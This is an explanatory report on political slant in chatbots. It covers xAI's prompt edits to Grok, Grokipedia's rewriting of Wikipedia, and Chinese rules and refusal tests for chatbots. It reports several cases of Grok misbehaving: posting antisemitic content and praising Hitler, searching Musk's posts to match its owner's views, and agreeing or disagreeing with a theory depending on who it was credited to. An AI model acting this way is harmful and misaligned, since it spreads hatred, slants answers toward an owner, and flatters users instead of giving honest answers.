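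The method is imprecise because the same system prompt comes before every user message. A sentence about South Africa also precedes a question about baseball, and the model has to infer whether it applies. In May it often got this wrong. General wording is also ambiguous. "Politically incorrect" can describe a blunt opinion about welfare or a racial slur, and the model has to infer which one the company means from how people use the phrase in its training text.

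A prompt also leaves in place the political lean the model learned in training, which is likely to show on subjects the instructions do not clearly cover. The company can add a line for each unwanted answer, but every new line may change other answers, and testing them all would remove the speed advantage of editing a prompt.

Companies can alter a chatbot more precisely than by editing its prompt. Platformer contrasts Grok's prompt with Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration by Anthropic. Anthropic found the parts of its model that represented the Golden Gate Bridge and amplified them, so that the chatbot brought the bridge into everything. This took far more work than editing a paragraph. A slant added this way would also be harder for users to discover, since they can sometimes get a chatbot to print its prompt but not its weights.

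### July 2025: "politically incorrect" instructions and praise of Hitler

In June 2025 an X user complained that Grok had said right-wing violence in America was deadlier than left-wing violence, a claim multiple studies support. Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it. In another post, quoted by Musk Watch, he told the chatbot that its sourcing was terrible and added, "You are being updated this week". He also asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use in training. The replies included claims that second-hand smoke is harmless and that Michelle Obama is a man. Snoswell notes in *How do you stop an AI model from turning Nazi?* that nobody outside xAI knows whether the company used the replies.

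On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Within three days, new instructions in the published prompt told Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, "as long as they are well substantiated". Soon a user reported an answer in which Grok called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

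On 8 July Grok posted that people with surnames like "Steinberg" kept turning up in "anti-white" activism. When asked which historical figure could best deal with the problem, it named Adolf Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, apologised and temporarily took Grok offline.

Many observers blamed the line about political incorrectness. Musk said on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". On 12 July the Grok account posted a longer explanation, which the programmer Willison (2025) reproduces. xAI had removed parts of the instructions to see how the answers changed, and it blamed three lines that differ from the two in the published prompt. The lines told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should match the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human". According to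 xAI, these lines together made Grok join in with whatever hatred was already in the thread.

This explanation fits the episode well, since the worst posts came in reply to provocations. It does not rule out the published lines as a cause, because xAI released only its conclusion and not the experiments. The company removed the permission to be politically incorrect after the posts, which suggests that it suspected that line, but restored it a week later. Under either explanation, people at xAI had chosen a chatbot that would offend the "politically correct", though there is no sign that anyone intended the praise of Hitler that resulted.

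### An answer changed overnight

xAI launched a new model, Grok 4, on 9 July. The next day an X user asked Grok for the biggest threat to Western civilisation, a question reproduced by Latin Times. Grok named misinformation and disinformation, citing the World Economic Forum and government assessments among its sources. Musk replied: "Sorry for this idiotic response. Will fix in the morning." The Daily Beast observed that he had not explained which answer he wanted, but that he had previously named falling birth rates, Democratic judges and empathy as grave threats. The new answer was "low fertility rates", according to Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025).

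Musk's promise and Grok's new answer are both on record, but xAI did not say what it had changed to produce the new answer. The prompt of 11 July told Grok to be more independent and to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". That instruction alone could have changed the answer, since the old one relied on such sources. A single changed answer could be chance, but this one came within a day of Musk's promise and matched a concern he had often voiced.

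### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

Users of Grok 4 soon noticed that it sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering. Willison asked it for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Grok searched X for posts "from:elonmusk" on the subject. In its displayed reasoning, quoted by the Daily Herald, Grok wrote that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". AFP got a similar result when it asked whom Grok supported for mayor of New York, but found that Grok did not mention Musk in most cases.

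The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that Grok gave a longer answer with a range of sources when Willison's question began "Who should one" instead of "Who do you". The published prompt told Grok to find sources representing all sides of a controversial subject, but it did not tell Grok to consult Musk. Willison therefore guessed that Grok was drawing on the facts that xAI had made it and that Musk owned xAI, and so used Musk's views as a guide for its answers.

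xAI largely confirmed this. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the company explained that the model reasons that an AI has no opinions, then looks for what xAI or Musk has said in order "to align itself with the company". On 15 July xAI added an instruction that answers must come from independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Two days earlier, a comment in the prompt had described the behaviour as wrong for a truth-seeking AI and promised a fix to the underlying model.

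If xAI's account is right, nobody chose this slant towards the owner, so it would count as an inherited lean under the definition used here, even though it led to Musk's opinions. Outsiders cannot check the account because xAI published no system card, a technical document describing a model's training and testing, for Grok 4 at launch.

*Don't Change My View* (2025) reproduces a version of the prompt that also lets Grok ignore "user-imposed restrictions" if a subjective political question demands a certain format or a partisan answer. Political orientation tests make such demands, so a questionnaire may measure different behaviour depending on whether Grok is given this prompt.

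### The New York Times analysis

In September 2025 The New York Times published an attempt to measure the effects of the changes. Its reporters took 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research centre at the University of Chicago. To recreate earlier versions of Grok, they accessed it through the API and supplied the system prompts that xAI had used at different dates. eWeek's *Elon Musk’s AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports that they analysed thousands of answers.

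By 11 July xAI's updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage FlowingData quoted.

These counts are weaker evidence of an overall shift than they seem. Suppose 21 answers moved right and 14 moved left. If each answer had been equally likely to move either way, at least 21 of the 35 would have moved right about 16% of the time. The counts also don't measure how far each answer moved.

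Grok's answers to individual questions are stronger evidence. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* compares its responses when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the 16 May prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". With the 6 July prompt, written after Musk complained, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. On 8 July Grok said the number of genders was "potentially infinite", but by 11 July it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two.

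The Times also tested a version of Grok for businesses, which did not have xAI's editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral, close to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. This is good evidence that the slant of Grok on X in mid-2025 came mainly from the prompt. The prompt's few general sentences about the media and political correctness had no consistent effect on subjects such as abortion, which fits the limits of steering a model by prompt.

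### Grok in 2026

Musk merged xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, in February 2026, and some reports now call Grok's maker SpaceXAI. By then there was evidence that Grok favoured him on subjects other than policy too. In late 2025 a user told Grok that the Roman Empire fell because its population declined. According to screenshots described by Gizmodo, Grok agreed when the user credited the theory to Musk and disagreed when the user credited it to Bill Gates.

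*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish study from Chalmers University of Technology, is the most detailed test of a 2026 version of Grok. The researchers paired each of 107 policy proposals with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay, a speech or a social media post. Most of the proposals came from online questionnaires that match Swedish voters with parties. Each pairing had three versions, one neutral, one asking for support and one asking for opposition. This made 24,717 prompts for each of six models, or about 148,000 texts in all. The researchers tested Grok 4.3 through an API between 30 July and 12 August.

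Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then classified each text. It gave +2 to a text that argued only for the proposal, +1 to one mostly for it, 0 to a balanced one, −1 to one mostly against and −2 to one only against. A model's position on a proposal is the average over its answers to the neutral versions, leaving out refusals. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 11 texts only for it, 1 mostly for, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 only against. Its position is therefore

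(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 = −0.46.

The other five models averaged +0.83. The table gives some of the proposals on which Grok differed most.

| Proposal | Grok 4.3 | Average of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| Health and school staff must report undocumented migrants | +1.22 | −0.03 |
| Introduce a third legal gender | −0.46 | +0.83 |
| Repeal the Gender Recognition Act | +1.92 | +0.79 |
| Allow deportation of people with dual citizenship | +1.55 | +0.68 |
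| Deport foreigners at once, even for minor offences | +1.43 | +0.63 |
| Ban burqas and niqabs in public | +1.36 | +0.54 |
| Allow life sentences for teenagers | +1.07 | +0.36 |

When asked to write an essay on a proposal, most models tend to argue for it, so a positive score does not mean that a model is conservative, or even that it supports the proposal in other settings. Grok showed this tendency most strongly. More than half of its texts were exclusively supportive on 50 of the 107 proposals, compared with 2 for GPT. Supporting the proposal is the conservative position in all but one row of the table, so this tendency may account for some of Grok's distance from the others. It cannot explain the result in the remaining row, on a third legal gender, where Grok argued against the proposal while the others argued for it.

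Claude and Grok also seemed to differ in direction when compared with the parties. Claude's texts were on average equally far (1.72) from the socialist Left Party and the nationalist Sweden Democrats, while Grok's were 1.92 from the Left Party and 1.57 from the Sweden Democrats. Grok was closest to the centre-left Social Democrats and the centre-right Moderates, practically tied at 1.49. After the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, no model's distances to the parties differed by a statistically significant amount, so Grok did not clearly side with a party, and its departures were on particular subjects. The researchers had also not finished checking Gemini's classifications against human judgement.

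The requests contained only the writing tasks, so the instructions that xAI gives Grok on X probably did not affect the results. In the Times analysis a year earlier, Grok without those instructions resembled its rivals. If both results are right, some of the slant that came from the prompt now comes from the model's training. But the two tests used different questions, languages and versions of Grok, so they do not establish this.

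In Convovo's October election test, Grok 4.7 usually named the Republican when forced to choose a candidate, even in 47 of 72 heavily Democratic districts. Bot Mutiny reports that Grok's search results included X in 41% of answers. When the researchers switched search off, Grok mostly declined to choose. OpenAI's model was at least as partisan in the other direction, choosing the Democrat in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts. The researchers also noticed extra hidden instructions in some requests to Grok, according to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026). If the company adds unpublished instructions, the prompts on GitHub are an incomplete record of what it tells Grok to do.

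### Why some tests still find Grok on the left

*Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) calls the evidence on Grok's politics mixed, citing studies that place it with the left-leaning majority of models and one that found it the only right-leaning model of eight. Andrew Hall, one of the political scientists behind the survey of 10,000 Americans, writes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture* that respondents rated Grok the most left-wing model. Promptfoo's *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* placed Grok 4 left of centre but closer to neutral than most models, and found it harsher on Musk's companies than any other model tested. Grok also gave slightly more left-only than right-only answers in the Washington Post test.

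Some of these tests measured different products. The Times showed that in 2025 Grok gave different answers with and without xAI's prompt, and researchers who use the API may test only the version without it. Hall's survey covers models released by late summer 2025, so it also misses any later retraining. This explains the differing results well for 2025 but less well for 2026, when the Post and the Swedish researchers both tested Grok 4.3 through an API and got different impressions of it.

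Those two results are easier to reconcile if the corrections affected some subjects and not others. A model that inherited a left lean and was then adjusted on migration and gender would lean left on health care and right on deportation, so its average score would depend on the mix of questions. The tests agree where they overlap most closely. The Post found Grok on the right on transgender rights, and the Swedish researchers found it on the right on gender.

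Grok is also unusually blunt. Promptfoo found it the most likely of its four models to take extreme positions. On Khetan and Khetan's 0-to-20 scale of moral certainty, Grok scored 17.9 and Claude 10.0. Grok's political score also varied more between scenarios than any other model's, with a standard deviation of 30.8, compared with 8.1 to 25.4 for the other seven. A chatbot that states left-wing views without hedging on some questions can strike Americans as the most left-wing of all, yet still average near the centre because it states right-wing views just as bluntly on others. Together with the uneven corrections, this bluntness explains the mixed results better than the idea that Musk's efforts failed altogether, since he has changed a number of answers, though without making Grok consistently conservative.

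### What an owner gains

*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (2026) distinguishes two sources of media bias that economists have studied, readers' demand and owners' choices. Gab's position mostly reflects demand. Musk could also profit from demand. Otto Kässi, a former Oxford researcher, told Business Insider that anti-woke training sets Grok apart from its rivals and that "there seems to be an audience for it". But an owner who wants to spread his views may slant a product even if he loses customers.

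A simple model shows how far such an owner would go. Let s be the amount of slant, from 0 (the answers users like best) to 1 (so slanted that everyone leaves), and suppose a share 1 − s of the users stay. Each remaining user brings in m in revenue. Each also moves towards the owner's views in proportion to s, and the owner values this at vs. He therefore maximises

(1 − s)(m + vs).

The owner's best choice is s = ½(1 − m/v) if v is larger than m, and no slant otherwise. With m = 1 and v = 2, he chooses s = 0.25 and loses a quarter of his users and revenue. With v = 4, he chooses 0.375. Even an owner who cares nothing about money stops at 0.5, because he cannot persuade people who have left. A political owner therefore has a reason to prefer a slant mild enough for users to tolerate, and to avoid anything like the events of July 2025.

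Evidence from older media supports both motives. Gentzkow and Shapiro's study of American newspapers found that the owner's identity explained little of the slant after accounting for readers' politics. But *Local News and National Politics* (2019), by Gregory Martin and Joshua McCrain, compared local television stations bought by Sinclair, a conservative broadcasting group, with other stations in the same markets. After the purchase, the Sinclair stations covered more national politics, moved to the right, and lost a small number of viewers. A company following its audience would not have made those changes, at least in the short run.

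Musk's interventions look more like Sinclair's. They followed his own complaints, sometimes within a day, rather than any survey of users. Low fertility particularly preoccupies him, and a company trying to please conservatives in general would have had more obvious threats to choose from. The instruction that shielded him from criticism served no customer, although xAI denies that he had any part in it. He can also afford to lose users, since Grok now belongs to a company that earns money from rockets and satellite internet.

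It is less clear that the slant has hurt Musk. Grok 3 reached the top of Apple's app store in February 2025, and nobody has published figures that separate the effect of Grok's politics from that of its abilities or its place inside X. Hall's survey suggests the slant should hurt him somewhat, because Democrats and Republicans both liked neutral answers best.

### The argument that Grok corrects a bias

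Musk's defenders can argue that he is removing a slant, since most other chatbots lean left. There is good evidence that they do. Even Democrats in Hall's survey saw a left lean in most models, and Americans saw one in Grok too. If Grok started on the left, a push to the right could have moved it to the middle, and a push towards the middle is not slant under the definition used here. The argument also has political support from Vice President JD Vance, who in December 2026 accused the people building AI of pushing their politics on users. Molloy (2026) replies in *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* that Musk is the one who has been caught doing that.

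Someone trying to correct a chatbot's political lean would add missing arguments and apply the same standard of evidence to both sides. Some of xAI's instructions do this, such as the request for sources representing all parties, but many of the changed answers do not. In the answer about Western civilisation, xAI replaced one contestable opinion with another that its owner held. On political violence, Grok replaced a research-supported claim about deaths with a claim about the number of incidents, which favoured the other side. A balanced answer would have given both measures.

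Grok can also be defended without claiming that it is neutral. If ChatGPT leans left and Grok leans right, people can choose between them, as they do with newspapers. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, came close to this argument when he told Wired that models could lean slightly towards Trump "because he won the popular vote". But people can only choose between viewpoints if they know which one they are getting. Musk is unusually open about his dislikes, and xAI has published more of its prompts than many companies. Snoswell credits him for this openness but also calls his approach more deceptive than his competitors', because he advertises the result as objective truth.

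## Grokipedia: an encyclopedia written by one company's model

Musk also claims that Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes and xAI owns, is objective. It opened on 27 October 2025 with about 885,000 articles. By August 2026 the count given on its front page was more than 6 million, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*. Wikipedia has 68 million articles across all its languages.

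Musk says he built Grokipedia because Wikipedia is too liberal. He calls Wikipedia "Wokepedia" and says it becomes an extension of "legacy media propaganda" by accepting it as a valid source. Engadget's *X's Grokipedia is online after it briefly crashed out* quotes his post calling Grokipedia "a necessary step towards the xAI goal of understanding the Universe". Semafor's *Elon Musk launches ‘anti-woke’ online encyclopedia powered by AI* (2025) compares the two encyclopedias' introductions to George Floyd, whom a Minneapolis police officer murdered in 2020. Wikipedia's was about the murder and the protests that followed, while Grokipedia's was about his criminal record and "riots causing billions in property damage".

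### How Grok writes and revises articles

Musk said that programmers told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete", as Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*. Wikipedia's licence permits this. *What did Elon change?* (Triedman and Mantzarlis, 2025) compared 99.8% of the articles available at launch with Wikipedia's. More than half largely followed the original, Triedman and Mantzarlis write in Indicator's *Grokipedia cites a Nazi forum and fringe conspiracy websites*. The article on buttocks was virtually a copy, according to Michigan Public (2025). Grok had substantially rewritten a smaller share, often on sensitive subjects, and added many less reputable sources. An average over the whole encyclopedia would therefore hide most of the slant.

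Readers cannot edit Grokipedia articles directly, but they can highlight a passage and propose a change, which Grok approves or rejects. McGrady (2025), in *With Grokipedia, Top-Down Control of Knowledge Is New Again*, sees the project as a step backwards from Wikipedia, where volunteers argue over changes in public. Grok also reviews edits that it has proposed itself, and by early 2026 it was making most of the suggestions, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). In DiResta and Robertson's sample of about 225,000 suggested edits, two automated accounts submitted 57.8%, and 13 people submitted 42.6% of the rest.

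Grok usually decided on suggested edits within minutes until about 24 April 2026, when it stopped reviewing them. xAI did not announce this, and DiResta and Robertson found no article that had changed in the following three months. Adair notes that updates resumed in late September. An apparent mass rewrite in March had also caused the public log to list many accepted edits as rejected. The log is the main public record of how Grok edits the encyclopedia, so outsiders have little other evidence of who introduced a slanted passage.

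Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter, found invented political criticism in his own Grokipedia entry. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, Savage (2026) says the entry claimed that the conservative Washington Examiner had demanded he retract coverage, when in fact he had asked the Examiner to retract false statements about him. The rest of his biography was accurate, and he thinks the error came from Grok's effort to include a conservative complaint. In *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (2026), he describes hearing from a volunteer who had suggested more than 100 edits to Grokipedia. She explained that anyone who wants a correction has to persuade the AI to make it.

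Other errors have no political slant. Adair, who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 mistakes in the article about him, and a second article merged his career with that of a baseball player who died in 2002. Errors in Grokipedia are therefore weak evidence of slant unless they tend to favour one side.

The Decoder looked for signs that xAI had told Grok to slant articles. Outside Grokipedia, the same model used words such as "racism" and "antisemitism" about the AfD, a far-right German party, but those words were missing from Grokipedia's text. The Decoder concludes that the bias is intentional and that Grok seems to have internal instructions to avoid Wikipedia and tone down charged language. Such instructions would explain the difference, but a model may also use milder words when asked for an encyclopedia article than it would in a chat.

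### Three explanations for the difference from Wikipedia

Grok scored left of centre in some tests, so its encyclopedia might have leaned left too. A paper from Trinity College Dublin, *Grokipedia*, expresses doubt that an AI encyclopedia could avoid the biases in its training data. In *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, Philipp Koch and Alexander Posztos measured how biographies of American politicians changed in the encyclopedia.

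The researchers began with a list of people who have articles in at least 15 language editions of Wikipedia. In February 2026 they found 98,013 of them in both English Wikipedia and Grokipedia, including 1,162 Democratic or Republican politicians. On 8 November, five days after the midterm elections, they collected the politicians' articles again and added 452 current officials and candidates, for a total of 1,614.

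To score an article, they split it into sentences and dropped any with fewer than five words. A classifier, a model trained to label political text, then estimated the probability that each sentence's author supports conservatives and, separately, the probability that the author supports liberals. From these they calculated

lean = (average probability for conservatives) − (average probability for liberals)

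shift = (lean on Grokipedia) − (lean on Wikipedia).

A positive shift means that Grokipedia's biography seems to have a more conservative author than Wikipedia's. For example, both encyclopedias report that Mike DeWine, the Republican governor of Ohio, signed a law against most abortions in 2019, but only Grokipedia's sentence begins by calling him "a longstanding pro-life advocate". The classifier put the probability of a conservative author at almost 1 for Grokipedia's sentence and almost 0 for Wikipedia's.

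In February, 89% of the Republican biographies had shifted right, and the average shift was 0.126. For the Democratic biographies, the figures were 53% and 0.001. The averages barely changed between February and November, despite the March rewrite. Across all 98,013 people, most of them not American politicians, the average shift was 0.002. Koch and Posztos tested three explanations for the gap between the parties.

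One is party favouritism. If Grok simply favoured Republicans, they should all gain about equally, whatever their views. For 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress, the researchers could check this against a score based on voting records, which runs from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). The shift was not equal. It rose steadily with the score:

shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × (voting score).

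By this formula, a Republican at +0.6 moves right by 0.203, a moderate Democrat at −0.2 moves right by 0.022, and a liberal Democrat at −0.6 moves left by 0.069. The Democrats' average move is near zero because moves in opposite directions cancel each other.

This supports the second explanation, that Grokipedia amplifies each politician's ideology. On Grokipedia, an author's apparent lean rises 2.08 times as steeply with a politician's voting score as it does on Wikipedia. The ratio is close to 2 within each party, so the party label cannot account for it. It also holds when the two articles are similar in length, so Grokipedia's longer articles are not the cause either.

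But the stretching is uneven. The constant 0.067 moves a politician exactly in the centre to the right, and only Democrats to the left of about −0.3 move left. Koch and Posztos have good grounds for rejecting simple party favouritism, but their own formula includes a shift to the right in addition to the amplification.

The researchers suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. If other language models do this too, the amplification could have arisen without anyone at xAI choosing it. The researchers did not test another model, but having ChatGPT or Gemini write the same biographies would help settle the question.

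The third explanation is the owner's politics. Musk's campaign group, America PAC, spent at least $100,000 on the race of each of 27 Republicans in the sample. Their biographies shifted right by 0.172, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference of 0.016 is well within the margin of error (−0.039 to 0.072). Grok also did not edit the favoured politicians' articles more often during the campaign.

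This is fair evidence against large favours for the candidates Musk funded, though a small favour could have gone undetected with so few politicians. It is much weaker evidence on whether Musk's politics shaped the encyclopedia, because the test would not detect a slant that favoured all conservatives, whether or not he had funded their campaigns.

### Four models as judges

The July 2026 audit *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia*, by Filippos Vlahos, Guillaume Bied and Tijl De Bie of Ghent University, covers far more countries. It compares articles on 1,394 people from 145 countries who served in government between 2016 and 2023, only 75 of whom were American. The researchers described each politician's ideology using experts' ratings of their party on nine subjects, including economic policy, immigration and LGBT equality.

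Four models then rated each article separately for its treatment of the politician, from −2 (strongly biased against) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). One of them was Grok 4, from the family of models that writes Grokipedia. The table shows the share of articles each model rated neutral and the average strength of bias, regardless of direction.

| Judge | Neutral, Grokipedia | Neutral, Wikipedia | Bias, Grokipedia | Bias, Wikipedia |
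|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.2% | 34.7% | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Grok 4 | 65.6% | 70.0% | 0.42 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 79.2% | 86.7% | 0.28 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.2% | 89.7% | 0.20 | 0.13 |

All four judges rated Grokipedia as the more biased of the two encyclopedias, but they disagreed greatly about how much. DeepSeek rated both encyclopedias mostly neutral, while Claude rated both mostly biased. The gap between the encyclopedias' average bias ratings was nearly six times as large for Claude as for Grok. All four judges gave the same rating to only 24% of articles, though their ratings seldom differed by more than one point. Vlahos and colleagues had no human ratings to check the judges against, so the ranking of the two encyclopedias is more reliable than any one judge's estimate of how many articles are biased.

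Grok's assessment of its own encyclopedia is harder to dismiss as bias against a competitor. That assessment was also the most lenient towards Grokipedia relative to Wikipedia, as one might expect if a model treats its own style as normal.

The researchers also estimated how the ratings change with a party's ideology, holding the other subjects constant. Politicians from parties one standard deviation further to the economic right were rated 0.221 points higher on Grokipedia, with no detectable difference on Wikipedia. A similar increase in a party's support for LGBT equality was associated with ratings 0.095 lower on Grokipedia and 0.077 higher on Wikipedia. But Grokipedia's ratings were also 0.119 higher for politicians from parties committed to democratic norms, so the differences do not all follow the usual left-right divide.

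### Where the studies agree, and Wikipedia's own lean

Both studies found that a politician's ideology affects their treatment more on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, and that Grokipedia treats conservatives more favourably. Their findings on liberals differ. Koch and Posztos found that articles about the most liberal Americans seem to have a more liberal author on Grokipedia, while the audit found that Grokipedia treats socially liberal politicians less favourably.

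The two results may be compatible because they measure different things. The classifier cannot reliably distinguish support for liberals from a long description of a politician's liberal positions, whereas the audit's judges rated praise and criticism. The audit also gave everyone in a party the same ideology score, so it could not detect stretching within a party.

Both studies use Wikipedia as a baseline, but Wikipedia is not neutral. Rozado found in 2024 that it tends to describe right-of-centre public figures somewhat more negatively than left-of-centre ones, and the audit's judges rated it as favouring social liberals. A shift to the right of Wikipedia could therefore be partly a correction, which Musk says he wants.

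A uniform left lean in Wikipedia could explain the constant 0.067 in Koch and Posztos' formula, because it would add the same amount to everyone's shift, but not why the shift grows with a politician's ideology. For that, Wikipedia would have to make conservatives sound less conservative and liberals less liberal than they should. The study cannot rule this out, since nobody knows how strongly a fair biography should score on the classifier. But moving liberal politicians further left is hard to explain as a correction of liberal bias.

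The audit depends less on Wikipedia because the judges rated each article separately. However, their definition of neutrality came from Wikipedia's policy, which might have given Wikipedia an advantage. When Vlahos and colleagues removed the definition and repeated the test on 100 pairs of articles, 86% of the ratings stayed the same. Wikipedia could still have a subtler advantage, since language models are trained on it and may treat its tone as normal.

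xAI could have used Wikipedia's lean to defend Grokipedia. Its reply to press questions at launch was "Legacy Media lies", according to Fortune (2025), which does not address any particular article or say how Grok decides what is neutral.

### How the slant reaches other chatbots

An encyclopedia article shows every reader the same text, stays online and looks like a work of reference, whereas a slanted answer in a private chat reaches one person, who may get a different answer the next day. Other AI systems can also retrieve the article and repeat it to people who have never visited Grokipedia.

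AI chatbots already cite Grokipedia. Law (2026), in *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, counted about 356,200 citations of it in a database of AI answers kept by Ahrefs, the marketing software company he works for. Most came from ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had 24.9 million citations, about 70 times as many, but it also had an estimated 1,615 times as much search engine traffic. Relative to that traffic, AI systems cited Grokipedia about 23 times as often as Wikipedia. Grokipedia may therefore have much more influence through chatbots than one would expect from its readership.

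The count does not measure how much slant those answers passed on, since a chatbot can cite an article just for a date of birth, and many of the cited pages may be close copies of Wikipedia. In tests by the Guardian, GPT-5.2 used Grokipedia for claims about the Iranian government's ties to a telecommunications company and about Richard Evans, a British historian who testified against a Holocaust denier, according to Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia*. heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia content has turned up in Claude's answers too. These examples show that Grokipedia's content can reach users through other companies' chatbots, but not that it has changed the political balance of either chatbot.

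Reuse also makes a slant harder to notice. Someone who doubts Grok might ask ChatGPT for a second opinion and get an answer that draws on an article Grok wrote. Developers may also include Grokipedia in the pretraining data of future models, which would repeat its framing without a link that users could check. A correction on Grokipedia would not change a model already trained on the old version.

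## Chinese chatbots: political content required by the state

Musk chooses which of Grok's answers to correct, while the Chinese government sets political limits for every chatbot offered to the public in mainland China. Before releasing a chatbot, a company must show that it respects those limits. Users who dislike the result gain little by switching to another approved chatbot, because all of them must follow the same rules.

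### What the law requires

The main rules are the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold the twelve "core socialist values" that the Communist Party adopted in 2012. These include prosperity, democracy, freedom, the rule of law and patriotism, so they are little help to an engineer deciding whether an answer is acceptable. The article is more specific about what it forbids: inciting people to subvert the state or overturn the socialist system, endangering national security, encouraging separatism, and harming the nation's image, which a true statement could easily do.

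Article 17 covers services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which describes almost any general chatbot. Before release, their providers must complete a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes these requirements as an extension of an older system, in which the government makes internet companies censor their own platforms and fines or closes those that fail.

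The number of filed services has grown quickly. It had reached 611 by November 2025, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a study by the Central European think tank CEIAS, and 1,245 by the end of October 2026, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had registered with local offices. These use a model that has already been filed, and they must display the model's name and filing number. A small company that builds on a filed model therefore also takes on its political controls.

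Officials present the rules as protection for the public and the industry. In its notice, the regulator says filing is meant to promote innovation and orderly use. *AI support at heart of cybersecurity revision* (Jiang, 2025) quotes an official of the national legislature who justified tougher penalties by citing continuing cyberattacks and the repeated spread of illegal content. In July 2026 the regulator published a draft revision of its general rules for internet services, with a new section on AI. The text printed by Xinhua lists national security, the public interest and citizens' lawful rights among the draft's purposes. It also makes the leadership of the Communist Party a guiding principle, so the government is open about the political purpose.

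### From a clause to pass rates

A national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), sets out tests for the clause on values. It took effect on 1 November 2025 and builds on a technical document from February 2024. DeepSeek, Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped draft it. It is formally a recommendation, but officials can use it to assess filings, so a company that wants approval has good reason to follow it.

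The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image, but also terrorism and pornography. Nine concern discrimination. The other 14 include risks to trade secrets and privacy, and unreliable medical information. Much of the testing would therefore be familiar to a safety team at an American company.

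| Subject of the test | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sources of training data | Reject a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy" |
| Training data after filtering | At least 96% of a sample checked by hand must pass, and 98% of a sample checked by software |
| Keyword list | At least 10,000 keywords, updated weekly, with 200 or more for each of the eight risks to socialist values |
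| General test questions | A bank of at least 2,000, updated monthly; at least 90% of the sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | A bank of at least 500; the model must refuse at least 95% of the sample |
| Questions to answer | A bank of at least 500; the model may refuse at most 5% of the sample |

The limit in the last row matters most for slant. A model must answer questions on subjects including China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", so a company cannot comply by having its chatbot refuse every question about China. The chatbot has to discuss these subjects without harming the national image, which pushes the company towards an approved account.

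The thresholds also encourage companies to aim higher than the stated rates. The tester samples at least 300 questions that the model should refuse. With exactly 300, the model can answer no more than 15. If q is the probability that it wrongly answers a question, its chance of passing is

P = Σ C(300, k) qᵏ (1 − q)³⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 15.

A model that refuses 95% of such questions in the long run (q = 0.05) passes only about 57% of the time. It would have to refuse 97% of them to pass about 98% of the time.

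A model can still pass despite failing completely on one subject. A bank of 500 questions needs only 20 on separatism, so a model that answered all 20 and refused everything else would have a refusal rate of 96% and could pass. But officials do not rely on the thresholds alone. Pan and Xu quote the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, on specialised teams from the regulator that audited models with a strong focus on politically sensitive questions. The standard's translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology say it is unclear how far officials can enforce its stricter parts while companies compete fiercely and change their models so often.

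### How a company complies

A company can start by leaving unwanted text out of pretraining. During an enforcement campaign from April to July 2025, the regulator reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable sources and tightened its rules for collecting web pages. But a keyword filter that removes praise for a banned protest also removes neutral accounts of it. A model trained on no text about a dissident may then generate a false biography of that person.

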